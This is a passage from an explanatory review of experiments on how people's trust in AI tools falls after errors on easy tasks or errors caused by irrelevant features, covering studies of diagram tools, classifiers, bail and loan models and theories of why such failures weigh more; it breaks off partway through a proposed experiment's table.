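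Easy errors may still reduce trust more than other errors do. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and the data fit anything from a slightly smaller loss of trust after easy errors to an extra loss of around 3 cents. An extra loss of that size would be as large as the effect of seeing three errors instead of one.

One other measure did move in the expected direction. Before and after the tasks, participants rated statements about how useful they expected AI to be, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings fell more after easy errors, by 0.09 points. The evidence is weak, because the result is statistically significant only in a test that looks for an effect in one direction. The statements were also about AI in general, so the ratings do not measure how much people trusted the diagram tool.

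In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also looked at how often people read or watch anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never do, people who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. Those who follow AI more closely showed no such difference. After five easy errors, people who rarely or never follow AI also bid about 9 cents less than everyone else. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but they found this pattern after the fact, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

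### What could explain the different results?

The table compares what participants knew about the errors and how much more the easy or unreasonable ones cost.

| Task | What participants could learn about the errors | Outcome | Extra cost of easy or unreasonable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting targets | Easy misses were easier to spot | Trust in the aid and agreement with it | Less trust and more disagreement on difficult trials |
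| Sorting laptop and jacket sentences | No feedback | Estimated accuracy | 7 points, compared with errors on difficult sentences |
| School maths | The result of one problem | Estimated chance of success | About 5 points |
| Parenting questions | Two useless answers after three good ones | Trust and choice of link | 75% larger drop in trust; 39% chose the chatbot instead of 49% |
| Drawing diagrams | Ten results and a summary | Bids of up to almost 50 cents | About 1 cent, possibly due to chance |

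The maths and diagram results are closer than they look. If an easy failure lowers the expected chance of success by 5 percentage points more than a hard one, it should lower a bid for a 50-cent prize by about 2.5 cents more. The diagram experiment's results are consistent with a difference of that size, which the experiment could easily have missed because its sample size was chosen to detect a 5-cent difference.

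The parenting experiment is harder to reconcile with the bids, because parents' choice of link changed noticeably. This may be because they had to pick one of two free links, so a small loss of confidence could be enough to send someone who was almost undecided to the articles. The same loss might have little effect on a bid, which changes only as much as the person's estimate of the tool's value.

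Having money at stake could also have made people think more carefully. Participants who paid for the diagram tool had a reason to look past how silly a failure seemed and consider how often the tool worked. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the maths experiment also earned more for accurate estimates and still reacted more strongly to failures on easy problems. The parents could also earn a small bonus for accurately estimating the chatbot's performance.

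A more important difference may be how easily people could see the pattern of errors. The diagrams appeared in increasing or decreasing order of complexity so that participants would notice where the tool failed. Someone who saw it fail on three simple diagrams and then succeed on seven more complex ones could conclude that it was good at complex diagrams. That person might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, which would leave the average bid almost unchanged. A stable average could therefore mean either that people adjusted their bids in this way or that the pattern didn't matter to them.

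Parents had no such pattern to learn. They couldn't tell from an answer about baby food which other questions Dewey would misunderstand, so they may have thought it could fail on any question. Relatedly, Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in unfamiliar ways as long as they can predict when it will fail.

The diagram participants also read the percentage of errors before they bid. In the sentence experiment, people had to estimate accuracy themselves, and errors they had not noticed could not lower their estimate. A summary corrects for that because it counts errors on complex and simple diagrams equally. If errors on easy tasks usually reduce trust more because people notice more of them, the difference should shrink when everyone can read the total. A similar summary for the symptom checker would list the missed case of Addison's disease alongside the bad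 advice about chest pain.

The experiments also made errors strange in different ways. Anthis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task, while the parenting experiment varied how far the answer was from a sensible one. Leaving one arrow out of a simple diagram would be an error on an easy task, but the result would still resemble the right answer. Recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat suggests that the chatbot has not understood the question at all. People may react more to this sign of misunderstanding than to the ease of the task, though no experiment here varied the two separately.

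People who often hear about AI may already expect it to fail on simple things, so such a failure may reduce their trust less. This would fit the difference in bids between those who follow AI and those who do not. It might also explain why people lost trust in an automated aid after easy misses in a 2006 experiment, while they did not clearly do so with an AI tool in a 2026 experiment. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion.

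Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the errors occur at random or depend on something less noticeable than complexity, such as unusual characters in the diagram's labels. Many users would consider such characters irrelevant to drawing boxes and arrows. The researchers expect people to rely less on a tool whose failures they cannot predict, and they expect predictability to matter more than whether the tool fails on easy tasks. They would also explain to some participants when the tool fails, to compare people who know about the characters with people who see only that the tool sometimes gets a diagram wrong.

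## What happens when people see that an AI used a feature they think irrelevant?

People usually think worse of a system when they see that it relied on something they consider irrelevant or prohibited. In one small study, about one law student in ten would have deployed a bail model after seeing that it used race and gender, but most would have after reading a description that left those features out. In nearly all the experiments, though, people saw the reasons behind correct answers as well as errors, or saw no errors at all. None of those described below compared two groups who saw the same error and differed only in the cause they were given, so they are indirect evidence of how people react when an AI makes an error because it used an irrelevant feature.

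The woman with the blood clot found out about the typo by sending her message twice. If the symptom checker had instead highlighted "hello" and "thank you" as the words that most influenced its advice, she could have doubted the checker even if its advice was good. Researchers call such displays explanations, and other forms include marked regions of a photograph, bar charts and lists of rules. An explanation can shape what the user believes even if it is wrong about what influenced the system.

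### A wolf detector that relied on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

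The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations of the predictions and answered again.

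| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students judged the same predictions both times, so the number and difficulty of the errors cannot explain the fall in trust. The explanations they saw in between were probably the cause, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may have made some students more suspicious. The students were also an unusual audience, since most of them distrusted the classifier from the start and 12 had already thought it might be using the snow. Someone who had never studied machine learning might have been content with eight correct answers out of ten.

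Students who saw that the classifier relied on snow could predict some of its errors, such as misclassifying a wolf in a summer forest. They were asked about its performance in the real world, so it was reasonable for them to trust it less. Some may have done so because they expected such errors, without objecting to the use of snow itself.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without such training can recognise irrelevant features in an explanation. A classifier trained on posts from online discussion groups was 94.0% accurate on posts from that collection, but only 57.3% accurate on a separate set of texts about religion. Online workers saw the words that had most influenced its classification of ten posts and marked those that should not count. The researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words, showed explanations of the new version to other workers, and repeated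 this for three rounds. Accuracy on the separate texts improved, although the workers did not know those texts existed.

Workers removed about 200 words on average when shown posts chosen by the better of two methods. At least half of the workers picked 174 of these words, and all of them picked 68. The workers therefore largely agreed on which words were irrelevant, and removing those words improved the classifier. But this experiment did not measure whether the workers trusted the classifier less after seeing the words.

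### Race and gender in a bail model

In the bail study, people judged a model's rules without seeing any of its errors. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, first asked 47 law students which information a bail prediction should use and which it should leave out. All the students reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They chose from 37 features in the records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. Race and gender were clearly the features they most often wanted left out. The features that most students wanted the prediction to use were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

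The researchers then built a model that went against these wishes. It used race and gender but neither of the two features people most wanted. For 83% of defendants, it correctly predicted whether they would flee or commit a new crime. The model was a list of rules that a person could read, one of which classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

Next, the researchers generated three other lists of rules that described the model's behaviour in different terms. They measured how closely each list matched the model, a property called fidelity:

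fidelity = cases in which the explanation and the model give the same prediction / all cases

All three explanations had a fidelity of at least 97%, although two of them mentioned neither race nor gender. An explanation can conceal a model's sensitivity to race or gender because other features, such as a postcode, may carry much of the same information.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the real model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

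| What the student read | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Adding the features students wanted did not lead most of them to accept a model whose list also contained race and gender. When race and gender were absent, most students accepted the model even if the list left out the features they had thought most important. Their written reasons also mainly concerned race and gender. Each row had only about ten students, so 9.1% and 10% represent one person each, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the rows with race and gender and the rows without them is too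 large to be explained by chance.

The students' reasons for objecting are harder to determine. Using race in a bail decision raises moral and legal questions as well as the question of relevance, and law students have particular reason to think of the law. The initial survey asked which features were relevant and which should be left out, so a student could exclude race because they thought it was useless, unjust, or both. The final question was about deployment rather than accuracy, so a student who expected the model to be right 83% of the time could still refuse to use it, and the researchers would have recorded this as a lack of trust.

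The result shows that people can reject a model because of the features it uses, before it has failed, but not how much further their trust would fall after an error. Students who had read the real model's rules already trusted it so little that an error caused by its use of race could hardly have reduced their trust.

### Explanations that point to the background

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) offers a better test of features that are irrelevant but harmless, because few people have moral views about which part of a photograph a program should use to recognise a cat. Sixty students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. Two groups also saw red boxes around the parts of the picture that had supposedly led to the label. For one group, the boxes marked features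 such as ears, eyes and paws. For the other, they marked trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur. A third group saw only the labels. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and checked with other people that the two kinds seemed clearly different in quality.

Within each group, the labels were 95% accurate for some students and 70% accurate for others. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see every error. Afterwards, they predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

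Students who saw boxes on the background predicted fewer correct answers than students in either of the other groups, although the labels were equally accurate in all three. Their direct estimates of accuracy were also significantly lower than those of students who saw no boxes. Boxes on relevant features, the ears and paws, did not raise estimates above those of the group without explanations.

The boxes appeared on every photograph, so the students may have been reacting to the reasons behind the correct labels as much as to those behind the errors. The two levels of accuracy help to separate these possibilities. A student in the 95% group saw 2 errors in 40 photographs, and a student in the 70% group saw 12. If the boxes on the background did harm only by making each error count for more, then

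drop in perceived accuracy = number of errors × extra weight of each error

With an extra weight of one percentage point, the drop would be 2 points in the more accurate group and 12 in the less accurate one. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the boxes depended on accuracy. This suggests the students marked the classifier down for its reasoning in general, without penalising its errors more heavily. But each combination of boxes and accuracy had only about ten students, so the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference.

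### Do senseless reasons matter more when the answer is wrong?

Another experiment from the same year hints that they do. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to imagine running a company's social media pages and to pick out offensive tweets. Participants sorted 15 tweets alone, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. Some also saw four words marked in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or words picked at random.

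The researchers checked that the random words were poor explanations. They tested one of the classifiers, which was 76% accurate, on only four words from each tweet. With the four influential words, it always classified the tweet the same way as it did with the full text. With four random words, it did so 77% of the time. That is better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, but too low for the random words to explain its classifications.

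The table shows average trust, from a questionnaire that 286 people completed properly. The classifier with 3% accuracy had learned from reversed labels.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Influential words marked | Random words marked | No words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Marking random words as reasons lowered trust in the 76% accurate classifier by 0.4 points, about as much as trust fell when accuracy dropped from 97% to 76% with no words marked. But for the 97% accurate classifier, marking random words was no worse than marking the influential ones, and both reduced trust compared with no marking. Marking words did not change trust in the classifier that was almost always wrong.

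People with the 97% classifier saw at most about one wrong verdict in 15 tweets, while people with the 76% classifier saw three or four. Random words were thus worse than influential words only where people also saw several errors. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the errors and the nonsensical reasons each violated people's expectations. That would fit the idea that an error damages trust more when its cause seems irrelevant. But the researchers compared the groups two at a time, so they did not directly test whether random words harmed trust in one classifier more than in the other. The random words also accompanied correct verdicts, as the boxes did in the cat and dog experiment.

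With the 97% classifier, even accurate explanations lowered trust, so part of the loss may come from receiving an explanation at all. Two studies of an emotion detector suggest the same.

### When the reasons contradict the user's theory

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, tested a program called the E-meter, which rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It had learned from the diary entries of 164 people which of 600 words went with a good or bad mood, and it rated a text by adding up its words' contributions. In the study, 41 online workers each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience of their own while an on-screen gauge moved with every word. Some also saw each word coloured, from green for positive to red for negative. Afterwards, they rated how positive their text was, how positive the E-meter had rated it, and how accurate the E-meter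 was.

People who saw only the E-meter's gauge thought it less accurate the further its rating was from their own. This relation was weaker among people who also saw coloured words. They thought the E-meter less accurate than the gauge-only group did when its rating matched their own, but judged it less harshly when its rating was far from theirs.

So showing reasons made users give the program somewhat less credit for correct answers but judge it less harshly after errors. One user whose rating had been about right complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." The word "family" was highly relevant to this person's mood, but the program had its meaning backwards. Another user could not reconcile the negative rating with the number of coloured words. These complaints are about bad reasons in general, which include irrelevant features.

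If a patient gets poor advice from the symptom checker and sees no reason for it, she may imagine something worse than the truth. Showing her the cause could reduce the loss of trust, if it seems understandable. The E-meter mostly coloured words that people would expect to matter to a mood, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a cause that seems irrelevant would have the same effect.

In a second paper on the same program, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) argue that reasons can harm trust in a correct answer, depending on whether the user already has a theory of how the program works. The colours helped users who had no idea how the E-meter worked to form a theory. Users who already had a working theory tended to fixate on the flaws that the colours exposed, and lost confidence.

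The researchers connect this with the rules of ordinary conversation. People normally explain themselves when something has gone wrong or seems odd, so an explanation nobody asked for can itself seem odd. A patient who is happy with the checker's advice and assumes it reads like a nurse has no questions about it, so all she can learn from the coloured words is that it reads differently.

For this reason, comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none, as studies typically do, is a poor way to isolate the effect of an irrelevant feature. Both groups need an explanation, and only its content should differ. The cat and dog experiment and the tweet experiment include such comparisons, but they vary the explanations for all answers. To test whether the cause of an error matters, a researcher would have to keep sensible explanations for the correct answers and vary only the explanations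 for the wrong ones.

### What people do after seeing a bad reason

Trust and reliance can also diverge here. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) used a working system that answers questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" The study recruited 160 online workers, most of whom saw the system's answers to 20 questions, 16 of them correct. Some of these workers also saw the parts of the video and the detected objects and actions that led to each answer. Others saw explanations taken from different questions. After giving their own answer, everyone learned the correct one.

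People who saw the borrowed explanations agreed with the system less often than people who saw the real explanations or none. They also made more mistakes than people who saw no explanations. Yet the groups did not differ significantly when they estimated the system's accuracy at the end, or when they predicted whether it would answer new questions correctly.

The researchers interpreted this as mistrust, and it may have been, but the explanations also showed workers where to look in the video. If the system answers "yes" to the question about the orange and points to a part of the video in which someone peels a carrot, a worker who watches only that part will answer "no", even if she has no opinion about the system's reliability. People with borrowed explanations answered faster than people with none, which would make sense if they watched less of each video.

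In the tweet experiment, people who saw the 97% classifier's influential words marked reported less trust than people who saw no marked words. But when the classifier was wrong about a tweet they had first sorted correctly, they switched to its answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw no marked words. Each person had few chances to make this kind of switch, and the researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous. Still, an explanation may persuade someone in a particular case even while it lowers their trust in the system as a whole.

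*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in hiring decisions. The researchers asked 218 people to rate six applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's evaluations. For three applicants, the algorithm's score was 40% below their true suitability. Participants trusted the system less after these inaccurate scores, and how far a score violated their expectations statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust. The researchers measured these violations but did not vary them, so distrust may have made people more likely to report that a score had surprised them.

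People who received explanations kept their own ratings closer to the AI's bad scores than people who did not, although the researchers had expected explanations to make the bad scores easier to spot. Users may need to be fairly sure which features should matter before an explanation can alert them to a fault. If they are unsure, they may assume that the features in the explanation are the ones that matter.

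### When people accept the feature

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of people learning from a biased system what to consider relevant. Its 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time and were shown an AI's prediction for each one. The profiles came from real loans, but the researchers added either an invented gender or an invented university. They built the data so that the models would favour men, either directly or by marking down applicants from women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted timely repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

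Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each piece of information had raised or lowered the prediction. Those whose chart included gender rated the AI as less fair than people who saw no chart did, but a chart that included the university made no difference to the ratings. The university carried much of the same bias, but most people apparently did not connect it with gender.

People followed the bias even when they noticed it. Compared with no chart, a chart that included gender lowered the share of women whom participants predicted would repay on time by about 13 percentage points. A chart that included the university lowered it by about 7 points. Neither chart significantly changed predictions for men.

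Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Those without a chart relied on their own opinions of the universities, and some said they had never heard of one of them. Those with a chart often adopted the AI's view. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." This person may have had no view on whether the college should count until they saw the chart. They then treated a feature that could have damaged their trust as a reason to agree with the AI.

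The effect on trust was small even where the bias was visible. Before they began, participants rated AI in general on a five-point scale. Afterwards, they rated this AI lower on how well it worked, by 0.43 points if they had seen no chart and by 0.81 points if their chart included gender. The chart had a significant effect on only this one of the six aspects of trust in the questionnaire. These participants were much more forgiving than the law students, who had to decide whether to deploy a model that used race as well as gender. The loan participants also kept the final say over each applicant, so they could accept the AI as an adviser while disagreeing with some of its predictions.

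Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the AI predicted timely repayment for women only about 65% as often as for men. Some also learned which colleges had mostly female students. People who were told both, and whose charts included the university, then rated the AI as less fair, were less confident in it, and felt less safe relying on it. The share of women they predicted would repay on time rose by about 10 percentage points. They saw the same kind of charts as before, but now knew that the university could indicate gender. They had also been told directly that the AI was biased, so their new understanding of the university cannot account for the whole change.

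Other people have reacted to a visible bias by overruling the AI. According to Goyal and colleagues, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found that explanations highlighting protected features, such as gender, made an AI seem less fair, and that people who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when its prediction would have led to a fairer result. Nobody in the loan study learned whether a prediction was right, so we can't tell from it how people would have reacted to an error they knew gender had caused. Some would probably have excused it, since one participant wrote, even after hearing about the bias, that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

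## Why might such a failure weigh more than an ordinary error?

An error caused by a typo might reduce trust more than an ordinary error for at least five reasons. Users may take it as a sign that the system is bad at its job, notice it more easily, become less able to predict where the system will fail next, find that it violates their expectations, or see it as unfair or careless. Several of these reasons could apply to the same person. The idea that people read such errors as a sign of low ability has the most experimental support, but that evidence comes from experiments with easy tasks and unreasonable answers. No experiment seems to have separated all five.

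### A sign of low ability

People judging a system may imagine that it has a single level of ability in a field and that each task has a level of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the ability model. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Most modern school tests estimate pupils' ability with models of this kind. Under such a model, a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard.

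Suppose a patient thinks a symptom checker is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees it fail once. By Bayes' rule,

chance that it is strong = strong checker's failure rate / (strong checker's failure rate + weak checker's failure rate)

| Case it failed on | Strong checkers fail | Weak checkers fail | Chance that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | 33% |
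| Any case, if human difficulty made no difference | 15% | 40% | 27% |

Weak checkers fail 20 times as often as strong ones on easy cases, but only twice as often on hard cases. The larger this ratio, the more strongly a failure suggests that the checker is weak. A failure also changes what the patient expects on other tasks. Before the failure, she would have given the checker a 55% chance of handling a hard case correctly. That falls to 50% after a failure on a hard case and to 41% after a failure on an easy one.

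Users usually know how hard a task is for people but not how hard it is for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore assume that people mix the two:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with a λ of 1 judges the checker as if it were a nurse, while someone with a λ of 0, judging an AI that fails equally often on easy and hard cases, would reason as in the last row of the table. In the maths experiment, how hard a problem is for humans affected people's expectations of ChatGPT about half as much as their expectations of a person, which fits partial projection.

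The same reasoning can apply to features other than difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux applied it to how reasonable the parenting chatbot's wrong answers seemed. It could also apply to errors caused by typos, since nearly every reader can cope with a missing letter, while recognising a possible blood clot takes some skill. If the woman with the clot thinks that typos mislead 1% of good checkers and 20% of bad ones, then after such an error she would put the chance that hers is good at 5%.

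The diagram experiment, in which errors on easy tasks did not clearly reduce bids more than errors on hard ones, seems to count against the ability model. It may not, because participants saw successes as well as failures. Suppose strong tools fail on 10% of easy diagrams and 50% of hard ones, and weak tools on 25% and 75%. Seen alone, an easy failure leaves a 29% chance that the tool is strong, and a hard failure leaves 40%. Now suppose a person sees one diagram of each kind:

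- The tool fails on the easy diagram and draws the hard one. Strong tools do this 5% of the time (0.10 × 0.50) and weak ones 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so the chance that the tool is strong is 44%.
- The tool draws the easy diagram and fails on the hard one. Strong tools do this 45% of the time (0.90 × 0.50) and weak ones 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so the chance is again 44%.

The impressive success exactly offsets the embarrassing failure. This always happens in the Rasch model, the simplest standard model for school tests, where only the total score matters once everyone has answered the same questions, but not with the failure rates in the symptom checker example, where the same two patterns leave chances of 8% and 38%. So the ability model predicts a clear effect when people see one result alone, as in the maths experiment, but may predict none when they see the whole record.

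In the cat and dog experiment, poor reasons seemed to lower estimates of accuracy regardless of the number of errors. This is harder to explain with a model in which people learn only from successes and failures, because that model leaves out what they learn from the reasons behind correct answers.

### Errors that people notice

People can lose trust only because of errors they know about:

total loss of trust = number of errors × share noticed × loss per noticed error

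If users notice nine in ten errors on easy cases but only three in ten on hard ones, an error on an easy case will on average reduce trust three times as much, even if every noticed error reduces it equally. This could explain the results of the laptop and jacket experiment and the target-detection experiments, but not those of the maths and parenting experiments, where participants knew about every failure.

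Users often don't notice when an irrelevant feature causes a failure. Most patients, for example, would never trace bad advice to a typo. Such failures could therefore do little damage to a product's reputation, even if users lose a lot of trust when they do find the cause. An experiment in which participants are told the cause measures the trust lost per noticed error, so it would overstate the loss in everyday use.

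### Not knowing where the next failure will come

When two symptom checkers are equally accurate, the one whose errors are easier to predict is more useful. Suppose each gives bad advice on one message in ten. One fails on every message about a rash and on nothing else, so a patient who knows this can show her rashes to a nurse and follow the checker on everything else. The other fails without any visible pattern, so she must accept the risk every time or stop using it.

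An error caused by a typo could make the checker seem erratic, even if it had seemed predictable before. The woman may have expected it to struggle with rare diseases, but once she knows that a missing letter can change its advice, she can't rule out that an extra space or a "thank you" could do the same.

Lee and See's account of trust in automation helps explain why this might matter. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises it as saying that trust depends on performance (what the system does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its makers designed it). The typo error and the missed Addison's disease count equally against the checker's performance, but the typo error also gives users reason to doubt its process. The paper adds that an AI with a memory changes its behaviour in response to the user, so what someone has learned about it may stop being true.

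In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues had expected people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams to be less confident about predicting its performance and, because people dislike risk, to bid less. When the bids hardly differed, the researchers proposed that reliance depends on expected performance and on clarity, meaning how certain people are about what the tool can and cannot do. Clarity is easier to achieve with alignment, meaning a close match between the tool's pattern of successes and failures and what the user expected, because the user can generalise from fewer examples. A user can also achieve clarity without alignment, through long experience or because the pattern is easy to notice.

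A system doesn't have to resemble a person for people to know what to expect from it and use it without hesitation. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation.

Errors on simple diagrams didn't match expectations well, but their pattern was probably about as clear as that of errors on complex ones. The proposal therefore explains why the bids differed so little, though the result can't count as support for it, since the researchers made the proposal after seeing the result. A failure caused by a typo would usually be unexpected and without a clear pattern, so the proposal implies that users' reliance would fall more, and that some of it would return if they learned exactly which typos cause failures.

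Lost predictability does not fully explain the earlier results. Someone who is unsure where a system will fail should be less certain about its accuracy, but need not lower their best estimate of it. In both the maths and parenting experiments, people lowered their estimates more after easy or unreasonable errors.

### Broken expectations

A failure may also weigh more because it surprises people. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes the "perfect automation schema", a tendency to assume at first that automation is perfect. This leads people to trust it too much, and the trust "erodes quickly with any error". If so, the loss of trust should depend on how far a system falls short of what the user expected.

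The schema helps explain why any error damages trust in a machine, but not why a typo should do more damage than a missed disease, since both disappoint a user who expects perfection. For the typo to do more damage, the user must expect something more specific, for example that a machine may lack medical knowledge but will not misspell words.

An error can be surprising without being evidence of low ability. Suppose a fault in the telephone network garbles one message in a hundred, whichever checker the patient uses. Bad advice caused by this fault would surprise her, but good and bad checkers are equally likely to give it, so the chance that hers is good should stay at 50%. If her trust falls anyway, surprise could be the reason, since the error gave her no evidence of low ability.

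The two explanations also differ on arithmetic. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is hard for most people, so a user who assumes that the same things are hard for AI would forgive a chatbot for getting it wrong, while a user who expects computers to be good at arithmetic would not. At least one respondent in the study by Vafa and colleagues seemed to think like the second user.

The hiring experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues fits this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not vary people's expectations.

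If expectations matter, people who start with higher ones should lose more trust when an AI fails. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports how accurate people expected an AI to be before they had seen any results. Those more disposed to trust automation gave higher estimates, by about 8 points out of 100 for each unit on the trust measure. People who knew more about AI were also somewhat more optimistic.

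This seems to conflict with the diagram experiment, where people who rarely or never follow AI bid less than everyone else after five easy errors, which might suggest that people who know more about AI expect less of it. The two findings may be compatible, because a person can expect an AI to be right nearly always and still expect its few errors to be silly. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask people how many errors they expect and what kind.

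### Unfair or careless, not unlucky

Such a failure might lead users to judge more than the checker's competence. The woman might decide that its makers had not bothered to test it on ordinary spelling. A patient who makes more typos because English is his second language might also think the checker treats him unfairly.

Research on trust between people suggests that this could matter a great deal. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes breaches of competence from breaches of integrity, meaning failures to follow principles that the other person finds acceptable, and draws on a theory by Reeder and Brewer. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, perhaps because they are tired or not trying, so one poor performance is weak evidence that someone lacks skill. One excellent performance is good evidence of skill, because people without it cannot perform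 well. Honesty works the other way round. Dishonest people often behave honestly, especially when someone is watching, but observers assume that honest people never steal, so they judge someone dishonest after a single theft.

The ability model also implies that a single failure can be weak evidence of low ability, but only if the task is hard, because skilled people seldom fail at easy tasks.

In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues showed 71 students a recorded job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned an allegation that the accountant had understated a client's income on a tax return at her last job. In one version she had done this because she didn't know the tax rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. The table shows the students' average ratings, on seven-point scales, before and after they heard the allegation.

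| | Did not know the rules: before | After | Did it on purpose: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 5.57 | 3.68 |
| Her integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.11 | 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.84 | 2.00 |
| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 | 2.43 | 3.63 | 2.15 |

The likelihood of hiring her fell by 2.84 points when the error was deliberate and by 2.02 when it was not. So the same error can do more damage when people attribute it to a moral cause. But willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points in both versions.

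Ignorance of the rules also lowered her integrity ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened because the recording stopped right after the allegation, leaving students to wonder what else was wrong. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes a similar effect, in which a failure of competence makes people doubt a system's integrity. It also lists a third kind of breach, harm through neglect, which resembles carelessness more than dishonesty does.

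How people respond to attempts to repair trust may show which kind of breach they think they have seen. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, with 200 students, the accountant either apologised or denied the allegation. Students rated her integrity higher after an apology than after a denial when the alleged fault was ignorance (5.32 against 4.27), but lower when it was deliberate (2.73 against 4.39), presumably because an apology confirmed that she was dishonest. *Is Trust for Sale?* reports that financial compensation restored trust after breaches of competence but not after breaches of integrity. If users see a typo as a moral failing, an apology should therefore help less than it does after an ordinary error.

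It is less clear that people judge machines in this way. The evidence from robots is mixed:

- *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) found that moral violations did more harm than poor performance to people's moral trust in a robot and their willingness to work with it again. Compensation was the most effective repair.
- *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* found that failures of ability reduced people's positive feelings more when a robot committed them, while breaches of integrity or benevolence did so more when a human did. It measured feelings, which may not match trust.
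- In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a robot called Nao supported players in a game. Average moral trust was 4.21 when it supported them equally and about 2.6 when it did not. But participants marked questions about moral trust as not applicable to Nao about eight times as often as questions about its performance.

Users may direct their moral judgement at the makers instead. When Ashktorab and colleagues collected comments on a chatbot's sexist career advice, 12% blamed how people had programmed it and 9% blamed its training data, but another 10% blamed the user's own input or behaviour.

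A moral explanation fits the law students' rejection of a bail model that used race and gender, since they objected before seeing any errors. It fits the cat and dog experiment less well, because few people would find it unfair for a program to use a tree in its decision. It may therefore explain reactions to prohibited features better than reactions to harmless ones.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

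*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes two experiments that come close to contrasting an unlucky system with a faulty one. Participants decided whether to close a school because of expected snow, with help from automated forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. In one experiment, with 208 people, the errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather. In the other, with 163, they came from the algorithm's miscalculations. Because the two kinds of error were tested in separate experiments, other differences between the groups of participants could affect a comparison.

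A fuller test could extend the twenty-message experiment imagined earlier, in which the symptom checker fails only on the message about the calf. Everyone would see the same bad advice on that message, which contains the typo "swolen", and then the right advice on a second version. The second version would correct the spelling for half the participants, and for the rest it would keep the typo but add that the leg is warm and red. After every reply, a doctor would state whether the advice was right. The first group would probably blame the typo for the bad advice, and the second the missing symptoms. The extra loss is how much further trust drops in the first group than in the second.

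The researchers would then repeat this comparison five times with new participants, each time making one change for both groups.

| Explanation | Change for both groups | Effect on the extra loss if the explanation is right |
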